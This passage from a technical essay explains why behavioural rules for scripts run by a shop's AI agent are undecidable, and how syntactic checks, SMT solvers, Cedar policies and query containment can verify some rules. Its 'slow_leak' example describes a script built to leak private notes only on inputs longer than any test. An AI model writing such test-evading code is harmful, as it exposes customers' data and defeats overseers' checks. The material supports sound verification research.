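Here `Z = 1` is short for clearing Z and adding one. The first loop records in Z whether R is zero and puts the reduced number in B. The second loop runs only if line 4 is the current line. It stores the reduced number in R and marks line 5 as next in a second set of flags, the G flags. The third loop runs only if line 4 is the current line and R was zero, and it changes the next line from 5 to 7. An instruction that adds one needs only a loop like the second. At the end of each round, the program copies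 the G flags into the F flags and clears the G flags. If M halts, H becomes 1, no line's flag is set, and the remaining rounds change nothing.

Enclosing all this in `LOOP N` and `END` gives a LOOP program that answers the question "has M halted within n steps?" A dishonest author can put it into a script for the shop:

```
def slow_leak(request):
    record = read_record(request.customer)
    n = length(request.message)
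    h = 1 if M halts within n steps, otherwise 0
    repeat h times:
        send_mail(request.address, record.notes)
```

This script halts on every input. If M halts after 5,000 steps, the script mails out private notes whenever a complaint is at least 5,000 characters long. If M never halts, the script never sends mail. An algorithm that could decide whether any given LOOP script ever sends mail could therefore decide whether any given M halts, which no algorithm can do.

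Goldbach's conjecture gives an example that needs no simulation. A script can take a number n from the request, try all pairs of primes that might add up to 2n + 4, and send mail if none do. Each run tests one number and then stops. A checker that could always decide whether any run sends mail would settle the conjecture, just as it would for Turing-complete scripts. Restricting loops makes each run finite, but the checker must still account for infinitely many inputs.

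As in the first section, replacing the e-mail with a refund of 101 shows that compliance with the refund cap is undecidable too. The argument applies to any language that can express the simulation, including BlooP and Turner's total functional programming.

Whether a script sends mail after a private read on some input is still semi-decidable, and the search is simpler than for a Turing-complete language because the host can run the script to the end on one input after another. But no corresponding method can confirm in finite time that a script never leaks. If one existed, the host could run both methods side by side, and one of them would always finish with the right answer, which would make the mail question decidable.

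### Equivalence and degrees of undecidability

The same script shows that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all LOOP scripts. Suppose the approved script reads the record and then stops. The script `slow_leak` behaves exactly like it if and only if M never halts. Meyer and Ritchie state a related limit on compilers, that no algorithm can detect every LOOP program that could be rewritten with fewer instructions or less deeply nested loops without taking longer to run.

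A host can at least confirm that two halting scripts differ. It runs both on the same inputs, one at a time, and compares their tool calls until it finds a difference. This method does not work for a Turing-complete language, because if one script has finished and the other is still running, the host cannot tell whether the second will stop without making another call.

Matos (2006), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, measures such differences systematically. Partial recursive functions are those that programs in a Turing-complete language compute, including programs that give no result on some inputs. Matos classifies how undecidable each question on a list is for both kinds of function. He uses the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them in terms of facts that an algorithm can check.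 For example, a script leaks if *there is* an input on which it leaks, and it is safe if *for every* input it does not. Some questions need both phrases. A program halts on every input if *for every* input *there is* a number of steps after which it has stopped. The hardest questions of this form would stay undecidable even if one could look up the answer to every instance of the halting problem.

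The following table shows four of his cases.

| Question | For primitive recursive functions | For partial recursive functions |
|---|---|---|
| Is f(0) = 0? | Decidable | There is (semi-decidable) |
| Is f(x) never 0? | For every | For every |
| Do f and g agree on every input? | For every | For every … there is |
| Is f(x) = 0 for infinitely many x? | For every … there is | For every … there is |

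The first question concerns a single input, so for a halting language the host can answer it by running the program. The second has the same form as the shop's mail question, with "outputs 0" in place of "sends mail after a private read", and the restriction on loops makes it no easier. Equivalence becomes easier only in that a search will now find any difference. A shop still has no general method for confirming, before deployment, that a new script matches the approved one. The last question is equally hard for both kinds of function, although every run of a primitive recursive program halts.

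Matos also points out that the second question is hard even for programs with little computing power. For every primitive recursive function f, an algorithm can construct a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that equals 0 for some whole-number inputs exactly when f equals 0 for some input. This follows from work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, which showed that no algorithm can decide whether such a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. A script that evaluates one fixed polynomial at numbers from the request, and sends mail if the result is 0, can therefore be as hard to check as any other LOOP script.

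### Where equivalence becomes decidable

The full language is too expressive for a general equivalence check, so a host might try restricting it further. Meyer and Ritchie classify LOOP programs by how deeply their loops are nested. Programs in the class L₁ may have loops but no loop inside another, and programs in L₂ may nest loops two levels deep.

The simulation of M needs only two levels of nesting, because the loops inside `LOOP N` run one after another. A program that runs this simulation and outputs H is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 if and only if M never halts, so equivalence is already undecidable for L₂. Tsichritzis proved this in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) and gave an algorithm that decides equivalence for L₁. He found the same division for other questions and concluded that a "barrier of unsolvability" lies between the two classes.

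L₁ is easier because a loop without inner loops can do very little. In each round, every register receives either a constant or the previous value of some register plus a constant. The copying follows a pattern that eventually repeats. For example, if A and B start at 0, this loop leaves half of X in A, rounded down:

```
LOOP X
    C = A
    A = B
    B = C
    B = B + 1
END
```

A and B swap values in each round, and one of the values grows by one, so each value grows every second round. In general, the results of L₁ programs follow straight lines, apart from a limited number of special cases and a dependence on remainders, such as whether x is odd or even. An algorithm can compare two such functions case by case, but there can be many cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* (Hunt, Constable and Sahni, 1980) classifies equivalence for L₁ as NP-complete, and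 no known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The refund script is on the wrong side of the barrier because its loop over the orders contains an `if`, which LOOP can express only as another loop. The script therefore has loops nested two deep even before it computes the cap.

Whether equivalence is decidable depends on a language's basic instructions as well as on nesting. Beck's *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz* (1975) examines L₁ with further basic instructions. With an instruction that subtracts one, equivalence remains decidable, because an algorithm can translate the programs into Presburger arithmetic, a decidable logic of whole numbers and addition. If the language also has an instruction that adds two registers, equivalence becomes undecidable. A single loop can then multiply X by Y, adding X to Z in each of Y rounds, and a series of such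 loops can evaluate a polynomial.

Beck shows that equivalence can be undecidable even without loops if programs can combine their inputs by addition, multiplication and subtraction that stops at 0. An algorithm can check whether two ordinary polynomials are equivalent by comparing their coefficients. But subtraction that stops at 0 lets a program test whether two polynomials have equal values, so deciding equivalence would require solving the undecidable problem about polynomial equations. A shop that bans nested loops but lets scripts multiply and compare any numbers from the request therefore couldn't always determine whether two scripts are equivalent. Multiplying by a fixed number, such as a tax rate, is less dangerous because a program can do it by adding the same register repeatedly.

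Beck also describes a strange language that can compute every primitive recursive function and still has decidable equivalence. An algorithm goes through all definitions of primitive recursive functions in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. It compares each definition with all the earlier ones, and adds it to a list once it has found, for each earlier definition, an input on which the two functions differ. It can work on many definitions at once, so a definition that repeats an earlier function does not hold up the rest. The list then contains each function exactly once. Each program in the new language is a position on this list, so program 17 computes the seventeenth function, and two programs are equivalent only if they are the same number.

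This language is useless to the shop because nobody could reliably translate scripts into it. An algorithm that converted any LOOP program into its position on the list could also tell whether two LOOP programs are equivalent, by converting both and comparing the numbers, and no algorithm can do that for every pair. Beck therefore excludes such languages by requiring an algorithm that takes a program and values for some of its inputs, and produces a program for the remaining inputs. LOOP meets this requirement because a few extra instructions at the start of a program can set a register to any chosen number.

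## Which properties of halting programs can be decided

Rice's theorem does not hold for halting languages. For example, a host can decide whether any LOOP program outputs 0 on input 0, a non-trivial behavioural property, by running the program once. But the mail rule, the refund cap and equivalence are undecidable for LOOP. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) describes exactly which behavioural properties are decidable in a halting language.

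His result covers any *computably listed* class of functions that give a result on every input. This means that programs for these functions can be listed and numbered so that one algorithm can compute the output of program i on input x from i and x. For LOOP, an algorithm can produce the list by going through all texts by length, then alphabetically, and keeping the legal LOOP programs. The same method works for BlooP, Turner's total functional programming, and any other halting language whose compiler can recognise legal programs. Hoyrup also mentions the functions computable in polynomial time, and those that the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove to give a result on every input. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers here, but a number can encode a customer's request or a sequence of tool calls.

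### Running a program and reading its text

Matos (2015), in *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions*, asked whether a host that can run a program can answer more questions about its behaviour by also analysing its text. Running the program is enough to answer some fairly complicated questions. In one of his examples, n is the program's output on input 0, and the question is whether its outputs on inputs 1 to n are all prime. The number of runs needed isn't fixed in advance, but the first run determines it. Matos conjectured that access to the text of a LOOP program never makes more behavioural properties decidable than running it does.

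A similar result holds for Turing-complete languages. Suppose a host receives only Python programs that halt on every input, and someone else guarantees this. An algorithm that can read the programs' source code can then decide only the behavioural properties it could decide by running them. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) cite this theorem, due to Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and to Ceitin, in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*.

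However, the conjecture is false for LOOP. Hoyrup found a property that a host can decide from the text of a LOOP program but not by running the program, however many inputs it tries. The property concerns how simple the program's outputs are.

### Compressible outputs

Let the *opening* of length n be a program's outputs on the inputs 0 to n − 1. The *complexity* of an opening is the index of the first program in the list that produces it. Suppose the list begins like this:

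| Index | Output on input x | Opening of length 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | x | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2x | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| 4 | x² | 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 |
| 5 | 0 if x is below 5, otherwise 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The opening 0, 1 has complexity 1, because program 1 is the first to produce it. The opening 0, 1, 4 has complexity 4. An algorithm can compute the complexity of any opening in the list by running programs 0, 1, 2 and so on until one produces it, which works because every program halts. The corresponding measure for Turing-complete languages, Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable, because a search through the programs can get stuck on one that never finishes.

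Now choose a bound h(n) that an algorithm can compute, that never decreases, and that eventually exceeds every number. A program has the *compressibility property* for h if its opening of length n has complexity at most h(n), for every n. This is a statement about infinitely many openings, but Hoyrup's proof that it is decidable is short:

1. Let i be the program's index. Program i produces all of its own openings, so none of them has complexity above i.
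2. The program can therefore break the bound only at lengths n for which h(n) is less than i. There are finitely many such lengths, because h eventually exceeds i and never decreases.
3. For each of these lengths, the host runs the program to obtain the opening, computes its complexity, and compares the result with h(n).

For example, let h(n) = n. For program 4, which computes x², the host only needs to check lengths 0 to 3. The opening of length 3 is 0, 1, 4, which has complexity 4, so the program breaks the bound. For program 5, the host checks lengths 0 to 4. These openings contain only zeros and have complexity 0, so the program has the property. Its output changes later, but by then the bound is high enough to allow it.

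A host that could only run the program could never confirm this. After any opening, only finitely many values of the next output keep the complexity within the bound, because only finitely many programs have a low enough index. The host can't rule out a value that breaks the bound until it has seen the next output, and then it has the same problem with the output after that. The index solves the problem by limiting the complexity of all the openings at once.

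The shop has no obvious use for such a rule. The check is also extremely slow because, as Hoyrup notes, the complexity function usually lies outside the class of functions it measures. For LOOP, this means no LOOP program can compute the complexity function.

### Hoyrup's theorem

The other basic decidable property is that a program gives particular outputs on a finite set of inputs, which the host can test by running the program on them. Hoyrup proved that every decidable or semi-decidable behavioural property is a combination of such input-output conditions and compressibility bounds.

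A property is semi-decidable if and only if an algorithm can list pairs of an opening v and a bound h such that a program has the property exactly when it matches at least one pair. A program matches a pair if it begins with v and has the compressibility property for h. The list may be infinite. A property is decidable if and only if both it and its negation have such a list. The host can then decide the property by going through the two lists in parallel until it finds a match.

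For a property that depends only on tests, such as "the output on input 0 is even", the bounds rule out no programs. The list combines each suitable opening with ever looser bounds, and every program satisfies some of those bounds.

The main step of the proof shows how little the text adds to running the program. Suppose an algorithm P confirms some behavioural property from the texts of programs. Suppose also that a host can run a program f but has no access to its text, and knows only that f behaves like one of the programs numbered 0 to k. The host can still confirm the property:

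1. It compares f with each of the programs 0 to k on more and more inputs, and crosses out any program that gives a different output.
2. At the same time it runs P on the text of each of these programs, and ticks those for which P confirms the property.
3. When every program has a cross or a tick, the host concludes that f has the property.

At least one of the programs behaves exactly like f, so it never gets a cross. If it has a tick, then f has the property and the conclusion is correct. If f has the property, the procedure finishes, because every program that behaves like f eventually gets a tick and every other program eventually gets a cross. For deciding or confirming behavioural properties, having the program's text therefore helps no more than being able to run the program and knowing an upper limit on its complexity. The length of the text supplies such a limit, since there are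 only finitely many programs of each length.

Hoyrup and Rojas had already proved a more general version that also covers the halting programs of a Turing-complete language. They also showed that a host with these two pieces of information cannot, in general, reconstruct a program text. The host can keep outputting the first program it has not yet ruled out. Its output eventually settles on a correct program, but it has no general way to detect when this has happened.

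### Rules about all inputs

The shop can check a script against any fixed set of tests. For example, it can run a new script on forty old complaints and see whether it issues the same refunds as the staff did. A rule such as "every refund is at most 100" covers infinitely many inputs, so the host would have to infer from finitely many runs and the length of the script that no other input will violate it. The host generally cannot do this for LOOP scripts, because a script like `slow_leak` from the previous section can obey the rule until a complaint is long enough for the simulated program M to halt.

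Matos proved a general version of this in his earlier paper. It covers any rule that requires every output to pass a fixed test for all inputs in some fixed set. For primitive recursive functions, such a rule is undecidable exactly when the set is infinite and the test is non-trivial, meaning that some numbers pass and others fail. If the set is finite, the host can try every input. If all numbers pass or all fail, the answer is the same for every program. Otherwise the argument about `slow_leak` applies, with a failing number in place of the e-mail. If M ever halts, the function returns that number for every sufficiently large input, and an infinite set always contains such inputs.

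Guaranteeing that scripts are fast does not help either. The script `slow_leak` simulates M for only as many steps as the complaint has characters, which takes polynomial time. In a language that can express exactly the polynomial-time functions, the answer to the shop's second question could be yes for every script, given a suitable polynomial, but the mail rule and the refund cap would still be undecidable.

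### How many tests show that two programs are equivalent

Finite-state programs also form a computably listed class, so Hoyrup's theorem applies to them. But an upper limit on program size is much more useful for these programs, because it also limits how late the first violation can come. Checking the refund script against the mail rule involved fifteen pairs of states. A shortest path to a violation never visits the same pair twice, so if a five-state script can break the rule, some trace of at most fourteen labels breaks it.

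The same idea applies to equivalence. A *test bound* for a language is an algorithm that takes two programs and computes a number B. If the programs differ on any input, they differ on at least one of the first B inputs in a fixed ordering of all possible inputs. For example, two polynomials in one variable with degree at most d are the same if they agree on d + 1 different inputs.

For a halting language, equivalence is decidable if and only if there is a test bound.

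- Suppose there is a test bound. The host computes B, runs both programs on the first B inputs, and compares the results. Every run finishes, and the programs are equivalent if they agree each time.
- Suppose instead that an algorithm decides equivalence. To compute B for two programs, first use this algorithm. If the programs are equivalent, let B be 0. Otherwise run both on one input after another until they differ, which must happen eventually, and let B be the number of inputs tried.

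The bound in the second half of the proof has no practical use, since anyone who can compute it has already decided equivalence. The first half is useful when somebody finds a bound by other means. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe testing software against an executable specification as an attempt to use input-output examples to show that two programs are equivalent. They allow that the examples may give only probabilistic evidence. If a test bound is known, agreement on enough examples proves that the programs are equivalent.

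Two deterministic finite automata with m and n states are equivalent if they agree on all texts of up to m + n − 2 symbols. This can be proved by sorting the states of both automata together into groups. The first split separates the accepting states from the others. If this leaves only one group, the automata both accept everything or both accept nothing, so they are equivalent. Otherwise there are two groups, and the next round separates any states that a text of one symbol distinguishes, meaning that reading it leads to acceptance from one state but not from the other. Later rounds use texts of two symbols, then three, and so on. Once a round separates nothing new, no later round will either. Every earlier round adds at least one group, and there can never be more than m + n groups, so at most m + n − 2 rounds after the first split separate any states. Therefore, if any text distinguishes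 the two start states, a text of at most m + n − 2 symbols does.

The bound cannot be lower in general. Over a one-symbol alphabet, one two-state automaton can accept exactly the texts of even length, and another can accept only the empty text. They agree on texts of length 0 and 1 and first differ at length 2, which is 2 + 2 − 2.

The refund script in the finite-state language has five states, and the approved script has six. Adding a state to each that rejects moves the script does not allow gives automata with six and seven states. Texts of up to 11 labels are then enough to compare them. With six possible labels, there are about 435 million such texts. A computer could try them all, but the merging algorithm reached the same answer after six merges.

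LOOP has no test bound, because equivalence of LOOP programs is undecidable. Short programs can run for a very long time before they halt, so there is no computable limit on how late a script like `slow_leak` first misbehaves. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps when started on an empty tape. If `slow_leak` simulates this machine, it will leak the customer's notes on any complaint of at least 47,176,870 characters and pass every test with a shorter one. By contrast, the class L₁, in which no loop contains another, must have a test bound, since Tsichritzis showed that equivalence is decidable there.

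### Checking the text instead

The shop can avoid these limits by choosing a syntactic property. For example, it could require every refund call to have the form `issue_refund(order, min(..., 100))`, with any expression in place of the dots. A checker can verify this from the program text in any language. If a script has no other way to reach the tool, it stays within the refund cap whatever its loops do. Rice's and Hoyrup's theorems concern only behavioural properties, so neither applies. The checker will still wrongly reject some scripts, such as one that caps its refunds with an `if` instead of `min`.

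The text of a LOOP program also shows how deeply its loops are nested, and Matos points out that this depth limits how fast the program's output can grow. A host can therefore sometimes confirm that the output stays below a given function for all sufficiently large inputs, which it seems no host could do only by running the program. However, the nesting depth isn't always enough to decide this, because a program with deeply nested loops may still produce small outputs.

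Some facts about how a program runs are also decidable, even in a Turing-complete language. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. A host can check this by running the program for up to seven steps.

### Checking every input

The shop can also limit the inputs. If a halting program can receive only finitely many different inputs, the host can run it on all of them. This settles every behavioural question about the program, including the mail rule, the refund cap and equivalence with an approved script. The host must also enforce the limit when the script is in use, because checking all complaints up to some length does not protect against `slow_leak` if customers can send longer ones.

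The number of runs needed doubles with each additional bit of input. A 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values, which a host that does a million runs per second can try in less than a tenth of a second. A 32-bit input takes about 72 minutes. A 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values and would take about 585,000 years, or 585 years on a thousand such machines. These times assume that every run is short, which a halting language does not guarantee.

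Whatever the tools return also counts as input. If each price in a customer's record is a 16-bit number, four prices make 64 bits, so the shop cannot try every possible record. But it can still check the refund script by combining exhaustive testing with a syntactic check. The shop can see from the script's text that no round of the loop uses a value computed in an earlier round, so it can test the body of the loop on a single order. An order has one of 65,536 prices and is either lost or not, which gives 131,072 cases. If the refund stays within the cap in all of them, it does so for records with any number of orders. This would not work for a script that adjusts each refund according to the total already paid out, because each round would depend on the earlier ones.

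## Languages whose rules fit a decidable logic

If a script uses only certain operations, a host can check it without trying every possible record, which is impractical once a record holds a few prices. The host turns the question "does any input break the rule?" into a formula, and an algorithm settles the formula for all inputs at once. This works if the formulas belong to a *decidable logic*, one for which an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is true. The language designer therefore starts with such a logic and admits only operations that translate into it.

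### Presburger arithmetic

The best-known decidable logic of this kind is *Presburger arithmetic*. Its formulas can use whole numbers, addition, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". They can multiply a variable by a fixed number, since 3x is short for x + x + x, but cannot multiply two variables. According to *Tarski's influence on computer science*, the logician Alfred Tarski suggested that his student Mojżesz Presburger look for a decision method as an exercise, and the solution became Presburger's master's thesis in 1928.

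The method removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time. Take the statement "for every x there is a y with x < y and y < x + 2". A whole number lies strictly between a and b exactly when a + 1 < b, so the part about y can become x + 1 < x + 2, which no longer contains y. Subtracting x from both sides leaves 1 < 2, which is true for every x, so the statement is true. Some steps need an additional test, as when "there is a y with y + y = x" becomes "x is even".

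*Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* recounts Fischer and Rabin's proof that the time any method needs to decide Presburger arithmetic grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for formulas of length n. The best-known upper bound for a standard method is triply exponential. Programmers noticed the problem before theorists explained it. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that early computers could not carry out Presburger's algorithm, or several refinements of it, even for very simple formulas.

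Most of this computing time comes from alternating "for every" with "there is", which a host rarely needs to do. To check whether any order breaks a rule, it only has to look for one set of values that satisfies a formula with neither phrase. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) notes that practical applications mostly use this fragment because its complexity is comparatively low. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is still NP-complete, so some formulas may take exponential time.

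Small additions to Presburger arithmetic make it undecidable. Multiplying two variables is enough, because formulas can then express polynomial equations over the integers, which no algorithm can solve in general. Unrestricted loops have the same effect, because they can multiply by repeated addition. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) covers a less obvious addition, a yes-or-no property of numbers that the formula doesn't define. A pattern of yeses and noes along the number line can record a whole run of a program, and a "for every" statement can require each step to follow from the one before.

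### The refund cap as a formula

As before, the shop can check the body of the refund script's loop for a single order. Let p be the price of the order and r the refund. The call to `min` has two cases, and the script issues a refund r exactly when this formula is true:

```
lost and ((p ≤ 100 and r = p) or (p > 100 and r = 100))
```

The rule is that r ≤ 100 for every order. Its negation is that some order gets a refund with r > 100. The shop joins `r > 100` to the formula with "and", and gives the result to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.)

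A typical solver first treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and chooses values that would make the whole formula true. A separate procedure then checks whether the arithmetic is consistent. Here the solver might begin with p ≤ 100, r = p and r > 100, which is impossible because r would have to be both at most 100 and above 100. The solver records the conflict and tries the other case, in which r = 100 and r > 100, which is also impossible. No combinations remain, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no order can break the rule, however large its price.

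Now suppose the AI model writes a script that also refunds postage, but adds it after applying the cap:

```
if order.lost:
    amount = min(order.price, 100)
    amount = amount + order.postage
    issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The variable `amount` changes, so the translation gives each version its own name, a for the first and r for the second. With s for the postage, the formula including the negated rule is:

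```
lost and ((p ≤ 100 and a = p) or (p > 100 and a = 100))
     and r = a + s  and  r > 100
```

This time the solver finds a solution, such as p = 100 and s = 1, which gives a = 100 and r = 101. The shop can run the script on that order to confirm that it breaks the rule. Testing the script on forty old complaints about parcels worth less than 90, with postage of 5, would not have revealed the mistake.

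The same method can compare two scripts. The shop gives both the same order, calls their refunds r and r′, and looks for a solution in which r and r′ differ. A solver immediately proves that a cap written with `min` is equal to one written with `if order.price > 100`, which Kleene algebra with tests could not do.

Hoyrup's theorem still applies to such scripts, but unlike LOOP programs, they have a test bound. If a formula without "for every" or "there is" has a solution, it has one whose numbers have at most polynomially many digits in the length of the formula. This bound is far too large for testing every input, so solvers help by ruling out whole ranges of inputs in one step.

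A loop is harder to verify when its rounds depend on each other. Suppose each customer may receive at most 100 in total refunds. The script starts with `left = 100` and `paid = 0`, and for each lost order it refunds `min(order.price, left)`, adds the refund to `paid` and subtracts it from `left`. Somebody has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and that each round preserves. One that works here is "`left` is at least 0, and `paid` plus `left` is 100". The solver checks that each round preserves this invariant if prices are never negative, so `paid` never exceeds 100, however many orders there are. Checking a proposed invariant of this kind is decidable, but no algorithm finds a suitable one for every loop.

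The host also has to model numbers as the machine treats them. In Presburger arithmetic, numbers can grow without limit. In a language with 64-bit numbers, a sum that is too large may become negative, and a proof about unlimited numbers would not cover this case. Solvers can handle fixed-size numbers directly. Even multiplication is then decidable, because there are only finitely many cases, but the formulas can become very hard to solve.

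### Cedar

Instead of analysing scripts, a host can write its own rules in a language designed for a solver. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present such a language, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed and released as open source. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action that a *principal*, such as a user or an AI agent, wants to perform on a resource. The shop might write these three:

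```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

permit (principal in Team::"managers",
        action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { resource.lost };
```

The system allows a request if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. It denies everything else.

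Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation halts. Its policies cannot store data or act on the outside world, so the order in which they are evaluated does not affect the decision. They can add, subtract and compare numbers, but can multiply only by a constant. They can also test whether an item belongs to a set or a group, and match text against wildcard patterns.

To analyse policies, a compiler translates them into formulas for an SMT solver. It needs a *schema*, which lists the kinds of principals, actions and resources, and the data attached to each. Numbers become 64-bit values, and text and sets become the solver's own types for text and sets. The compiler does not know which users exist or which teams they belong to, so it represents this data with *uninterpreted functions*, about which the solver assumes only that the same input always gives the same output. If the shop wants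 to know whether its policies ever allow a refund above 100, the solver receives roughly this formula:

```
lost(resource)
and (amount ≤ 100 or ("managers" in teams(principal) and amount ≤ 500))
and amount > 100
```

It might return a manager, a lost order and an amount of 101. If the shop removes the second policy, the formula has no solution, so the cap holds for every possible set of users and orders.

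Cedar lets groups contain other groups but does not allow cycles, and the solver might produce data in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. The compiler by Cutler and colleagues prevents this by stating a condition separately for each entity the policy can refer to. There are only finitely many of these entities, which they call the policy's footprint. A single condition beginning "for every team" would also rule out cycles, but combining "for every" with uninterpreted functions makes the formulas undecidable, and the solver may then run out of time or return "unknown".

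A number that grows too large causes an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the system then ignores the policy in which the error occurred. If that policy was meant to forbid a request, the system could allow it. The translation therefore treats an error as a third possible result besides true and false, so the solver can find such requests.

Cutler and colleagues prove that the translation is sound and complete. For a comparison of two policies, soundness means that if the solver finds no difference, none exists for any valid request and data. Completeness means that any difference the solver finds is real, so a Cedar analysis produces no false alarms, unlike the sound checkers for Turing-complete languages. Zelkova, an older AWS tool for a different policy language, is sound but not complete.

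In 2024 this proof existed only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs for five analyses, including equivalence and whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows. The functions in a solver's answer cover infinitely many users, and the paper adds a method, missing from the earlier version, for turning that answer into a finite example that Cedar can run. The models took 158 hours to write and the proofs 505 hours. The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they cover a model of the analyses in the proof language Lean, not the Rust version that AWS runs. AWS compares the two every day on random tests.

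The analyses are fast on the published examples. Cutler and colleagues checked rewritten policies for three small applications, and translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Torlak ran about 1,500 queries on eight example applications in less than half a minute total and found possible mistakes in three of them. The largest example had only 15 policies, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the analyses would be for a company with thousands.

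### Checking the tool calls of AI agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control AI agents through Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it released in preview in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against Cedar policies before passing it on. Only the rules have to be in Cedar, so the agent's code can be in any language.

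AI models can also write the rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how an administrator states a rule in English and a language model translates it into Cedar. The service then checks that the policy refers only to existing tools and parameters, and uses a solver to look for policies that allow everything or nothing. In one example, a policy permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", but a customer can have only one tier. In another, one policy permits refunds below 100 to gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below 500 to the same customers, so the first never has an effect. A programmer could easily overlook both mistakes in a long list of policies.

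A Cedar policy evaluates one request at a time, so the shop's policies would allow ten refunds of 100 for the same lost parcel. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses this problem for transfers, where such a policy can cap the current transfer but cannot account for earlier ones. The mail rule also depends on history. The shop could include in each request whether the agent has already read a private record, and a policy could then forbid mail if it has. But the solver could not verify that information, and an error in the shop's bookkeeping would defeat the rule.

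Rules about order appear to be common. *FAVA* (2026) examined public projects with instruction files for coding agents and found such rules in 90% of them, for example that the agent must run the tests before committing code. Limits on totals are also difficult to enforce when several agents work at once. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), two agents work on a task with a purchase limit, and they exceed it together because each may buy one item. The system can prevent this by checking how many items remain under the limit and reserving one in a single indivisible step. *Agenra* (2026) proposes a policy language with built-in usage limits. Its analysis of whole workflows covers only a bounded number of steps, a common limitation when rules depend on earlier actions.

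### Database queries

Database researchers have studied the same trade-off for query languages. A *conjunctive query* asks for all values that satisfy several conditions joined by "and". Suppose the shop has approved the first of these queries, and a script submits the second:

```
approved(c)  if  order(c, o) and lost(o)
new(c)       if  order(c, o) and lost(o) and refunded(o)
```

The approved query finds customers with a lost order, and the new one finds customers with a lost order that the shop has refunded. The new query is *contained* in the approved one if, on every possible database, each of its answers is also an answer to the approved query. In that case, it gives the script only customers that the shop has already agreed to release.

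The shop needs to test only one of the infinitely many possible databases. It builds this database from the conditions of the new query, with one customer C and one order O that is lost and refunded. The approved query returns C on this database, so the new query is contained in the approved one. This test is enough because any database on which the new query returns a customer must contain facts of the same form, and the approved query will return that customer too. To test the other direction, the shop builds a database from the approved query, with an order that is lost but not refunded. The new query returns nothing, so the approved query is not contained in the new one. Containment of conjunctive queries is decidable and NP-complete, as *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) shows.

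Datalog is a query language that allows recursive rules, which refer to themselves. For example, it can find every parcel packed inside another, at any depth. A Datalog program always halts, because it can only combine values already in the database, and there are finitely many combinations. *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014) explains that containment, or whether one program's results are always included in another's, is undecidable for full Datalog. It becomes decidable if the rules are not recursive. A host can also decide whether a recursive program is contained in a non-recursive one, although the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially. Similarly, a host can check a program with a stack against a simple rule but not, in general, against another such program. Cutler and colleagues mention the undecidability of Datalog equivalence as an obstacle to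 analysing Rego, a popular policy language based on Datalog.

Counting duplicate rows makes even conjunctive queries difficult to compare. The number of times an answer appears is then a polynomial, a sum of products of the numbers of matching rows, so comparing two queries involves comparing two polynomials. *Attacking Diophantus* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether containment is decidable for conjunctive queries in this setting, and that it is undecidable for slightly richer queries. The paper extends the range of queries for which an algorithm exists.

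### Bosque

Cedar and conjunctive queries are specialised languages, while Bosque is an attempt to bring solver-based checking to general programming. *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (2024) claims that Bosque's restrictions allow code to translate "almost entirely" into logics that a solver can decide efficiently. The checker lists every error that could occur in a program, translates the relevant code for each one, and uses the solver to search for an input that triggers it.

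*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) explains that solvers have only semi-decision procedures for text and lists of unlimited length, so the checker limits their size. According to *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026), the checker then produces either an input that causes the error or a proof that no small input does. This approach assumes that nearly all errors show up on small inputs. A proof for all inputs requires invariants, which the paper suggests an AI model could supply.

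The assumption is reasonable for accidental mistakes, but not for untrusted code such as `slow_leak`. As with exhaustive testing, the host would have to refuse any inputs larger than those the checker covered. This would suit short complaints about lost parcels better than customer records with thousands of orders.

### Whether the rule is right

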